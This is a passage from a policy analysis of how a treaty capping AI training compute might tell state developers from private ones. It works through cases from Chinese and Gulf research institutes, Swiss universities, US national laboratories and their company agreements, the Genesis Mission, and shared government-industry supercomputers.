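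This comparison of American and Chinese developers leaves out how freely a company can refuse military work. An American developer can turn down a contract and explain why in public, though it may face consequences. A Chinese company's freedom to do so is harder to judge, partly because China's mobilisation and intelligence laws give the state powers that need not appear in a contract. Procurement notices cannot settle this, since they list the companies that bid but not whether any of them bid reluctantly.

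### A supplier and its customer

A developer does not become part of the state just by supplying an army. If a company sells translation software to the PLA, the PLA's wishes may explain the software but not why the company trained the underlying model or how large it made it. Similarly, under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a contract to install a finished model would not make the training run attributable to the state. A contract ordering a new model of a specified size might, and it is the strongest case for attributing a supplier's training run to the state.

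Even if all of Company A's government contracts came from the army, its planned run would still be private unless one of those contracts called for it. The result could be different under the American definition of a contributor. If military-industrial planners had set up the government cluster that Company A uses, cheap access to it might count as assistance. Institute B's public funding could also count if it came through a military-industrial programme, even if the institute had never sold the army anything.

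Under a treaty with an owner-based exemption, China could cite the Pentagon's list as evidence that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are military companies and therefore exempt from the cap. The United States would have to reply that the label is wrong, as Alibaba has argued in court, or explain why a company on the list doesn't qualify for the exemption. The second answer is defensible because the list and the treaty would define military companies for different purposes, but the drafters would have to write that distinction into the treaty before a dispute arose over a particular training run.

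## State-funded institutes that train large models

Some AI developers are neither companies nor government departments. A government usually founded them and pays most of their costs, but they have their own management, and many of their researchers also hold university posts. Like Institute B, most have no shareholders, so tests based on share ownership are little use in classifying them as state or private. The best-known examples are in China, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland.

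### Three laboratories in China

China has a legal category that deliberately blurs the line between state and private organisations. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) allows such an institution to register as a private non-profit, a company or a public institution, the usual form for Chinese universities and hospitals. In each case it is legally independent. Its board normally includes its funders and selects its head. It sets its own research topics and may sell services, but it should have a Communist Party organisation, and whoever established it can dissolve it.

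The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) calls itself a "private non-profit organization" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the science ministry and the Beijing city government set it up in November 2018, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). Its backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The ministry and the city also fund it, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble Western AI safety institutes. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, was its first dean and now chairs the board.

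BAAI's researchers seem to have considerable freedom. Huang said that the scholars it supports could pursue any AI project except those on an unpublished list, DigiChina reported. The American government nonetheless put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. In the Federal Register (2025), the government accused BAAI and a second organisation of developing large models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". BAAI called the decision unjustified and said its research was publicly accessible, according to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025).

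The Shanghai government, and perhaps the central government, funds Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was announced in 2020. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the computer-vision company SenseTime, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found some overlap between the two organizations' staffs. Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM, succeeded him in 2024. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters. It uses about 22 billion of them at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

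Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the city and Guangdong province support, is best known for lending out its computers. Its director, Gao Wen, also of Peking University, said its purpose was to supply the AI community with computing power, data and models (Gao (2020), in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*). In 2021 its cluster was used to train two of China's most advanced models, Huawei's PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. In 2023 the laboratory announced a 200-billion-parameter model of its own, PengCheng Mind. It also formally collaborates with the army's National University of Defense Technology, which gives it the best-documented military ties of the three institutes.

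### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is much easier to classify. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president. But TII depended on a private company for computing. It trained its Falcon models on Amazon's cloud, including its largest, Falcon 180B, in 2023. Its recent models are much smaller. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026), and a vision model released in May has 600 million (TII, 2026).

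Abu Dhabi's larger models now come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investment company Mubadala, has chaired the university's board of trustees. In May 2025 the university set up an Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. In September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, which MBZUAI (2026) presented as the work of "national institutions".

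In Switzerland, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which belongs to ETH Zurich. The federal government pays for most of the work and appoints both universities' presidents. The training runs on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano built with Nvidia chips. The state also owns a majority of the telecoms company Swisscom, the project's main corporate partner. According to CSCS (2026), the three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

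### Distance from the frontier

A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text or other data. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only those in use count. The rule gives rough figures for four of these developers' models:

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of a 10^26 cap |
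|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 4% |
| BAAI's Emu3.5 (2025) | 34 billion | over 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 0.8% |

The last figure covers only the continued training that turned an earlier model into Intern-S1-Pro, so the total is higher. K2 Horizon's largest model uses 23 billion parameters at a time, so it would have had to process more than 700 trillion tokens to reach the cap, nearly fifty times as many as Apertus.

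K2 Horizon is probably the closest of these to the frontier. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares it with several open and closed models. K2 Horizon scored 70.2% on a test of command-line tasks, against 80.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 8.6% on a test of research-level physics, against Luna's 21.0%. It beat Luna on a simulated banking task. The comparison omits the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the real gap to the frontier is wider. Apertus and the recent Falcon models are much further behind. BAAI's models are harder to rank because Emu3.5 and the system it presented in June 2026 are "world models", meant to predict how a physical scene will develop (CGTN (2026)).

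An exemption for public institutes would currently make little difference to their own work, because none of it approaches the cap. It would be far more useful to a company that wanted to train a model larger than the cap allows and could find an institute to partner with.

### Who developed K2 Think V2?

Two announcements of the same model, both dated 27 January 2026, show how hard it can be to name one developer. In the first, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, the American chipmaker Cerebras and IFM jointly announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters (MBZUAI (2026)). In the second, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), IFM's own team presented it as the institute's release. The contributions were roughly as follows:

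| Contribution | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Base model | IFM, which trained K2-V2 from scratch |
| Data and code for further training | IFM, which published both |
| Research staff | IFM's K2 Think team |
| Chips | Cerebras, which had run the first K2 Think for users on its own chips |
| Corporate partner | G42, which had also launched the first version with MBZUAI |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the model and code; terms for the datasets are "complicated", according to the European Open Source AI Index (2026) |

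IFM is the developer on almost any sensible reading. It trained the base model, its staff did the later work, and it published the result. Cerebras runs the finished model for customers and is named in the press release, but neither makes it the developer.

The first K2 Think is a harder case because IFM's researchers built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so a private Chinese company had done most of the computation behind it. Shanghai AI Laboratory also built Intern-S1, the predecessor of Intern-S1-Pro, on another Qwen model. An agreement that counted only the institute's final stage of training would miss nearly all the computation in such a model, while counting all the training would mean accepting that the model had two developers.

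Supplying the computers for training gives an organization a stronger claim to be a model's developer than running the finished model does, but it isn't sufficient. Amazon supplied the computers for Falcon, yet hardly anyone would call it the developer. For PanGu-α, the state laboratory owned the cluster, while Huawei had made the chips and the training software, and researchers from both worked on the model. In Chinese the model was also known as Peng Cheng PanGu, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as Peng Cheng-Baidu Wenxin. With names like these, a government and the company involved could each present the model as its own without lying.

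The best single criterion is probably who decides how large the training run will be and what happens to the weights afterwards. Data and code are poor evidence of who made these decisions, since anyone can download much of both. Staff are better evidence, though a company can second its employees to an institute. A licence at least shows who claimed the right to give the model away. If an institute decides on the run and a company keeps the weights, the agreement should treat both as developers.

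### From Tsinghua to Zhipu

People and methods also move from public institutes to companies. Zhipu, a start-up with state investors, grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019. One of its founders, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, also led BAAI's centre for open data research. Several other researchers from Wudao, BAAI's first large-model project, went on to lead start-ups, according to Jiang's *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (2024). Huang has called incubating companies a by-product of BAAI's work, which he described as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025)).

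Researchers at Tsinghua and BAAI published a training method called GLM in 2021, and Zhipu's models still carry the name. The next year the Tsinghua group trained GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model, with computing that Zhipu sponsored. Because the company was by then both using the university's research and helping to pay for it, calling that training run purely public or purely private would have been artificial. Zhipu has since overtaken the institutes. In IFM's comparison, its GLM 5.2 beats K2 Horizon on most tests.

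American officials added Zhipu, a company, to the Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI, a non-profit, about ten weeks later, citing China's military modernisation as a reason both times. Treating the two much the same is defensible in an export control, where the concern is who might end up with the technology. But an exemption has to separate them, because Zhipu can sell the models it trains and has investors who expect it to.

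A trained model is easier to transfer than a research group. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and adapt a model, including for profit. If an exempt institute trained a model above the cap and released it under that licence, any company could use a model that it was forbidden to train. Openness is a virtue in Apertus and K2 Horizon, which are well below any likely cap. Above the cap, however, the parties would have to choose between letting an institute train the model and letting it publish the weights.

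### Two opposite mistakes

A test based on public money would make ETH Zurich part of the state, along with many other universities that depend on government grants. The federal government also appoints ETH's president, which would support the same classification. But neither fact shows that a minister decided to train Apertus. Universities in China are closer to the state. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* quotes a passage describing the Party's extensive control over their administration, staffing and research priorities. Even there, a professor's grant is poor evidence that the government ordered a particular training run. Exempting all publicly funded universities would also give companies thousands of possible hosts for a large training run.

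The opposite mistake is to treat a legally independent institute as private. BAAI has a board, non-profit status and company backers, so a formal test would probably classify it as private. Considering how it is managed would not correct the error. According to *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (Xu, Ding and Liu, 2025), a Chinese article on the governance of research institutes, directors of state-owned institutes mostly work under a Party committee and directors of other institutes under a board. BAAI has the second arrangement, although a ministry and a city founded and fund it. China could then disclaim responsibility if BAAI, one of its leading AI laboratories, broke a training agreement.

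Here too, the parties could define the state more broadly for breaches than for the exemption. A government would be responsible for breaches by any institute that it founded, mainly funds or can dissolve, but the exemption would cover only training runs that the government had decided on and whose weights it would control. BAAI would then count as part of the state for breaches, but most of its research would count as private. ETH Zurich might also count as part of the state for breaches, which would make little difference to Switzerland as long as Apertus stays small.

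Institute B, which gets 70% of its funding from the government and 60% of its computing from a private partner, resembles several of these cases at once. Suppose it plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the cap. The partner's machines would do 1.2 × 10^26 of that, more than the partner could lawfully do for itself. If a ministry approved the run and the weights stay with the institute, the partner's role is much like Amazon's with Falcon, and the government has a fair claim to the exemption. If the institute's scientists chose the run themselves, as at a university, public funding should not exempt it. If the contract gives the partner a copy of the weights, the run is also the partner's, whatever share of the budget the government paid.

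## US national laboratories and their agreements with AI companies

The US government has funded privately managed laboratories since the Second World War. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, and universities, other non-profits or companies run all but one of them under contract. Since 2025, most of the leading American AI developers have signed agreements with the department or its laboratories. If a treaty exempted state developers, the United States would almost certainly want the exemption to cover the laboratories. The parties would then have to decide how much of the companies' work with the laboratories it also covered.

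### Public sites, private employees

Contractors operate 16 of the 17 US national laboratories. The government owns the site, and an outside organisation manages it under a management and operating contract, usually for five years at a time. Stanford University, for example, has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962. Three companies run the nuclear weapons laboratories: Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia runs Sandia, according to the council of laboratory directors (NLDC, 2021). The government itself runs the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to Anderson in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*.

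The scientists at these 16 laboratories generally work for the operator and are not civil servants. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* describes this as an advantage, because operators can attract leading scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory". The department can also replace an operator without disrupting the whole laboratory.

The government and the operator share control of a laboratory's work, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project and that Congress kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the objectives of the research programmes and controls security, safety and spending, while the operator handles daily operations. An energy secretary could therefore tell a laboratory to train a large model. But the laboratory's scientists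 could also propose one under a broad research objective, which would make it harder to identify a government decision to train it.

The government has a stronger claim than the operator to a national laboratory's results. Under the Department of Energy's contracting rules, in *Subpart 970.27—Patents, Data, and Copyrights*, the government generally owns the data that an operator first produces under the contract and has unlimited rights to use them. The operator may also use the data for its own purposes, subject to security and other limits. A non-profit or small business operator can usually keep title to its inventions, while a large company must assign title to the government unless the department waives this. At facilities mainly devoted to nuclear weapons or naval reactors, the government takes title whoever the operator is. An operator that holds title does so for the benefit of the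 laboratory, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2000).

Model weights would probably count as data or software under these rules. The government would then have broad rights to a model that a laboratory trained, but the laboratory's operator might also be able to use a copy. An exemption would have to forbid the operator from using copies of models above the cap.

An ownership test doesn't clearly classify Los Alamos as public or private, because the federal government owns the site but not Triad, the operator that employs the scientists. The international rules of attribution work better, since a programme that an operator carries out on the Department of Energy's instructions would normally be the state's conduct. It would be simpler still for the treaty to list the laboratories by name and exempt only their work under the operating contract, because they also work for private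 customers.

### What the agreements with companies allow

A memorandum of understanding records that two parties intend to cooperate. It usually commits neither of them to a particular project, and it gives the government no control over what a company trains.

A cooperative research and development agreement is a contract for joint research. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), the work has to fit the laboratory's mission, and the partner has to contribute more than money or equipment. A company may pay the whole cost as long as its own people take part in the research. A government contracting officer approves each project or a general scope of work that covers routine ones. Each side may keep its own inventions, and the company can negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, *Guide to Partnering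 with DOE's National Laboratories*, 2016). The parties can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years.

Companies can also pay a laboratory to do work for them. The department calls this a strategic partnership project, and LLNL's *Partnering & Funding Mechanisms* gives its former name, "work for others". The laboratory may not compete with industry, so the work must require its special equipment or staff. A US company that pays with private money can usually own the resulting inventions and keep the data confidential, though the government retains a licence to the inventions.

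Under the Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), another form of paid work, the laboratory's operator acts in its private capacity and accepts risks that the government cannot. The Department of Energy began ACT as a pilot and made it permanent in 2017, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about ACT*. The same scientists at the same site could therefore work for both the state and private customers, and a treaty that exempted everything at a listed laboratory would exempt the private work too.

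Under a procurement contract, the government pays a company for a product or service. A standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives the government unlimited rights in data that the company first produces under the contract, and lets the company claim copyright in that data. If the company developed something earlier at its own expense, the government's policy is to take only the rights it needs. A department that buys access to a finished model therefore has no say in how the company trained it, but if it orders a new model, it can write the size and purpose of the training run into the contract.

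| Agreement | Who usually pays | Who gets the results | Government control over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements | None |
| Cooperative research agreement | The company, the laboratory or both | Each side keeps its own inventions | Approval of the joint project and a share in the work |
| Paid work for others | The company | Usually the company | Little, beyond accepting or refusing the work |
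| Procurement contract | The government | The government has broad rights; the company may keep copyright | Whatever the contract specifies |

### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced an agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy the model, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances. The published terms give the company some influence over how the government uses the model, and they mention no government influence over how the model is trained.

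The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, reported that the model was running on a classified network by late August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as OpenAI's o3. The laboratory had installed a company's finished product, but the headlines of both announcements, in which it "launches frontier AI models", could give the impression that it had developed them. Neither announcement includes the price, the licence or the rules on who may copy the weights.

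### Anthropic and the nuclear security agency

Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, when the agency started to assess whether the company's Claude models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. After a year of tests in a secure environment, the two built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 21 August 2025) reported the work.

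The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the agency checked the results. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. On real conversations, it made some mistakes, such as flagging discussions of Middle East news.

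The two sides jointly developed a filter for Claude's conversations, and each contributed something the other lacked. But Anthropic's account mentions no government role in training Claude itself. A treaty that counted any joint technical work as state development would exempt a company's main model because officials had helped with a safety tool.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the energy department that aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the energy secretary to build a platform that combines laboratory supercomputers, commercial cloud services, federal data and AI models. The platform must be capable of "large-scale model training" and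 include "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for particular fields of science. The order sets no minimum size for these models and does not call for a general-purpose one. It leaves the secretary to write the policies on who owns and licenses what the partners produce.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) gives no terms, and says the signatories had either expressed interest or already had related projects. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says its memorandum covers information sharing and coordination, and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Anthropic called its arrangement a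 multi-year partnership in which it "seeks to provide" access to Claude and engineers to build tools for researchers. It had already introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. It connects its members and runs working groups, including one on developing and validating AI models. RTI International, a research organisation, administers it through TechWerx, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). By July the members included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Because a member can be a weapons plant or a chipmaker, membership does not show whether a developer is state or private.

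In July the Department of Energy selected 278 research projects for the Genesis Mission. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But companies were the largest group among the 342 participating institutions, with 157, partly because large teams needed an industry partner to apply. The selected teams get AI models and software through industry partners, and computing time at the national laboratories and partner facilities. Selection did not guarantee funding.

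In October, the Department of Energy announced twelve larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more small projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's name for all AI since September 2026.) The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures for training models, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop an AI platform for running particle accelerators. These are scientific tools, and some involve training specialised models.

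### Pledges of $800 million and $2.4 billion

The companies' support for the Genesis Mission includes much besides money. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members, including computing, credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and "direct funding". The department did not break down the total by type, so the cash share could be large or very small.

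In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reported that the pledges consisted of AI tools and compute credits, which are prepaid computing time. None of the reported pledges is described as cash. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Google pledged $150 million, as did Anthropic despite its separate dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026). The other six partners pledged the remaining $400 million.

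The two totals should not be added because the October figure may include some of July's commitments. The dollar values are also uncertain. If a company values its credits at the price it charges customers, providing them costs it less than the stated amount. 凤凰网 also noted that computing was scarce and expensive, and that it was unclear how the partners would reserve the promised capacity for scientists. Federal money is separate. The White House announced more than $5 billion in government commitments in July, according to *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026). The mission's director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that the mission is diverting funds from other research.

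A test based on government funding would miss these contributions, because here the developers support the state. Under an exemption, if a laboratory could spend the credits on training, a company could donate the computing for a run that it was forbidden to carry out itself, and the laboratory could be named as the developer. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier for the Chinese army's contracts, $2.4 billion would pay for about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 43 times the cap in the running example. Nobody has proposed spending the credits that way, and many of them may be good only for using finished models.

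### Do the laboratories train frontier models?

The public documents on these agreements mainly show laboratories using company models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models, Livermore has Claude, and the Genesis Mission's project teams get models from industry partners. None of the documents describes a laboratory training a frontier model from scratch or substantially retraining a company's model. A laboratory could still have done so, since a classified project would not appear in a press release and the companies have not published the detailed terms of their agreements.

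The known resources also fall short of what a frontier run would need. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would need about 15 months of continuous running to reach 10^26 FLOP. Some laboratories have or plan much larger machines. The October awards average about $13 million, which would buy only about a quarter of the cap even if a team spent it all on computing. However, the order gives the department a mandate for large-scale training, and the department could pool its budgets and machines for a single model.

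As with the public institutes in other countries, an exemption would therefore matter less to the laboratories' announced work than to a company looking for a partner.

### Selling, adapting and training to order

Suppose Company A sells a laboratory access to its new model and installs a copy on a classified machine. The company's 10^27 FLOP training run is still private, just as a supplier is still private after selling to an army. The same would be true if the company gave the access away as part of a Genesis Mission pledge.

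The laboratory has a better claim to being a developer if it helps adapt the model. Under a cooperative research agreement, laboratory scientists and Company A's engineers might retrain the finished model on federal nuclear data, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory would then be a developer of the adapted version. But this retraining uses only 5% of the compute the cap allows, so it needs no exemption. It also would not justify exempting the original run, which used 200 times as much compute and did not involve the laboratory.

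The case is harder if the two plan the full run of 10^27 FLOP together from the start. Company A could argue that a general-purpose model fits the laboratory's mission, since the Genesis Mission is supposed to speed up research in every field. It could also show that a government official had approved the project. But approving a joint proposal is weaker evidence of state control than ordering the work. The company would probably also expect to keep the weights, in which case the exemption should not cover the run, as with Institute B's partner.

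The type of agreement matters even for the 40% of the run that Company A plans to do on a government-owned cluster. If the cluster belonged to a laboratory, the company might use it as an ordinary customer under a user agreement, paying the full cost and keeping its results secret. The same computation under a cooperative research agreement would look like a joint project with the state, so anyone applying a treaty would have to consider what each side actually did.

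Training to government order is the strongest case for an exemption. The department could hire Company A to train a model for the laboratories and specify the size of the run, the data and the delivery date. The standard procurement clause would give the government broad rights to the result, but the company could still keep a copy. The contract would have to require Company A to hand over the weights and delete its own. Accepting these terms just to get an exemption would be expensive, because the company could not sell the model to anyone else. Company A would probably refuse them for its main product, since 92% of its revenue comes from other sources.

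## Computing clusters shared by governments and companies

A large training run needs thousands of chips, and inspectors can visit a building and count them. Negotiators might therefore trust hardware more than contracts or shareholdings, and treat a run as the state's if most of the computation happens on government machines. But it can be unclear whether a machine counts as the government's or a company's. The US energy department now shares new supercomputers with the companies that help pay for them, and it is offering federal land for private data centres.

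### Five roles

At least five roles matter in a training run, and a different party can hold each of them:

- The landowner owns the site.
- The chip owner can sell the chips or take them elsewhere.
- The operator runs the machines and decides which jobs they do first.
- The customer orders the computation and usually pays for it.
- The weights owner gets the trained model.

A company that trains a model on its own computers in its own building holds all five. When Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models, Amazon supplied and ran the chips, while the institute was the customer and owned the weights. Some American scientists will be in a similar position, because Microsoft is giving them $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

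Why a run takes place and who gains from it depend mostly on the customer and the owner of the weights, while the landowner may not know that it is happening.

### Supercomputers with a private half

Of the shared clusters, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has the best-documented terms. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes it as the first example of a partnership model in which the government and companies both invest and share the computing power. Lux has more than 4,000 chips from AMD, which is investing in it alongside the department. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at the laboratory, said Oak Ridge is leasing the system, not buying it, and provides the space, power and cooling (GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026)). The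 laboratory operates Lux for the department, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the laboratory (Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025)).

Oak Ridge National Laboratory measures use of Lux in node-hours, where a node is a computer with eight of the chips. Half of the 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half are for paid use by public and private partners, including AMD, which will use some for development and testing. A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months. Its project can start in any month and last up to five years.

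Lux arrived later than planned. The department had expected it in early 2026, and Tourassi later said July. It entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on 16 November and was live by 20 November, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026).

The machine is small by frontier standards. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, a full year of Lux comes to about 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly the cap in the running example. The 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Company A plans to do on a government cluster would occupy all of Lux for four years. (The chips' peak speed in low-precision arithmetic is about five times higher, but real training runs fall well short of the peak.)

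Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would be large enough. Its 100,000 Nvidia chips could do Company A's share in about 46 days at the same speed. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice and in a smaller system, Equinox, with 10,000 chips. Researchers are supposed to use both to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Government and industry will share the computing power, but the announcement does not give each side's portion. Nvidia says only that Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases".

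The department expected Equinox in 2026, and in May an Nvidia executive said installation was under way, according to gentic.news. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both systems as "in the planning stages", and Equinox was evidently not running when Lux became the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. The department still buys some machines through ordinary purchases, such as Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two more, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos with Nvidia chips, according to the NNSA (2026).

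### How quickly the division can change

A program called a scheduler divides a cluster among its users. Each user submits a job and requests a number of nodes for a length of time. The scheduler queues the jobs and assigns nodes as they become free, following priorities that the operator sets. The operator can also reserve a group of nodes, called a partition, for certain users or kinds of work, and can resize it by changing settings, without moving any hardware. Oak Ridge says that the partitions on Lux will depend on demand and "adjust over time".

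Training runs are easy to interrupt because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else a run needs to restart after a fault. The same files let a run continue on a different cluster. The move may take hours if the chips are similar, but switching from Nvidia to AMD chips takes more engineering.

The private share of Lux is half of the year's node-hours, not a fixed half of the cabinets. Oak Ridge's example of the minimum purchase is a partner using 400 nodes, or 3,200 chips, for eighteen days. An inspector who came on one of those days would find most of a government supercomputer working for one customer, possibly a private one, but a week later all of it could be doing public science. A treaty therefore has to classify each job on Lux rather than the whole machine once.

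### Private data centres on federal land

The government's role is smaller at the data centres planned for old nuclear sites. In July 2025 the energy department chose four places where it would invite companies to build: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

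Paducah is the furthest along of the four. In July 2026 the department selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and NextEra Energy to build and own the power plant. More than $100 billion in private money will fund the project, and construction should finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The government owns the site, a former uranium enrichment plant, and the department announced a similar project in March at its Portsmouth plant in Ohio (ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026)).

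At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, though the NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award. Oak Ridge and Idaho seem to be further behind. The government asked for proposals for both sites in September 2025 (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025) but appears not to have announced a winner for either.

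| Project | Land | Chips | Operator | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Federal | Leased by Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge, for the department | Genesis Mission, AMD, paying partners |
| Solstice and Equinox | Argonne campus | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers, with some industry use |
| Paducah | Federal | Not announced | Brookfield | Not announced |
| Savannah River | Federal | Not announced | Under negotiation | Not announced |

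Each customer's contract will determine who owns the weights. If an exemption covered all training on government land, a commercial developer could qualify by renting space at Paducah, where the government does little more than lease out the land.

### Classified clouds and China's network

Classified commercial clouds reverse the arrangement at Paducah, since companies own the chips and government agencies use them. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion, covering work up to the top-secret level. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. A test based on who owns the chips would classify a secret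 military training run in such a cloud as private, even though governments want to exempt exactly that kind of work.

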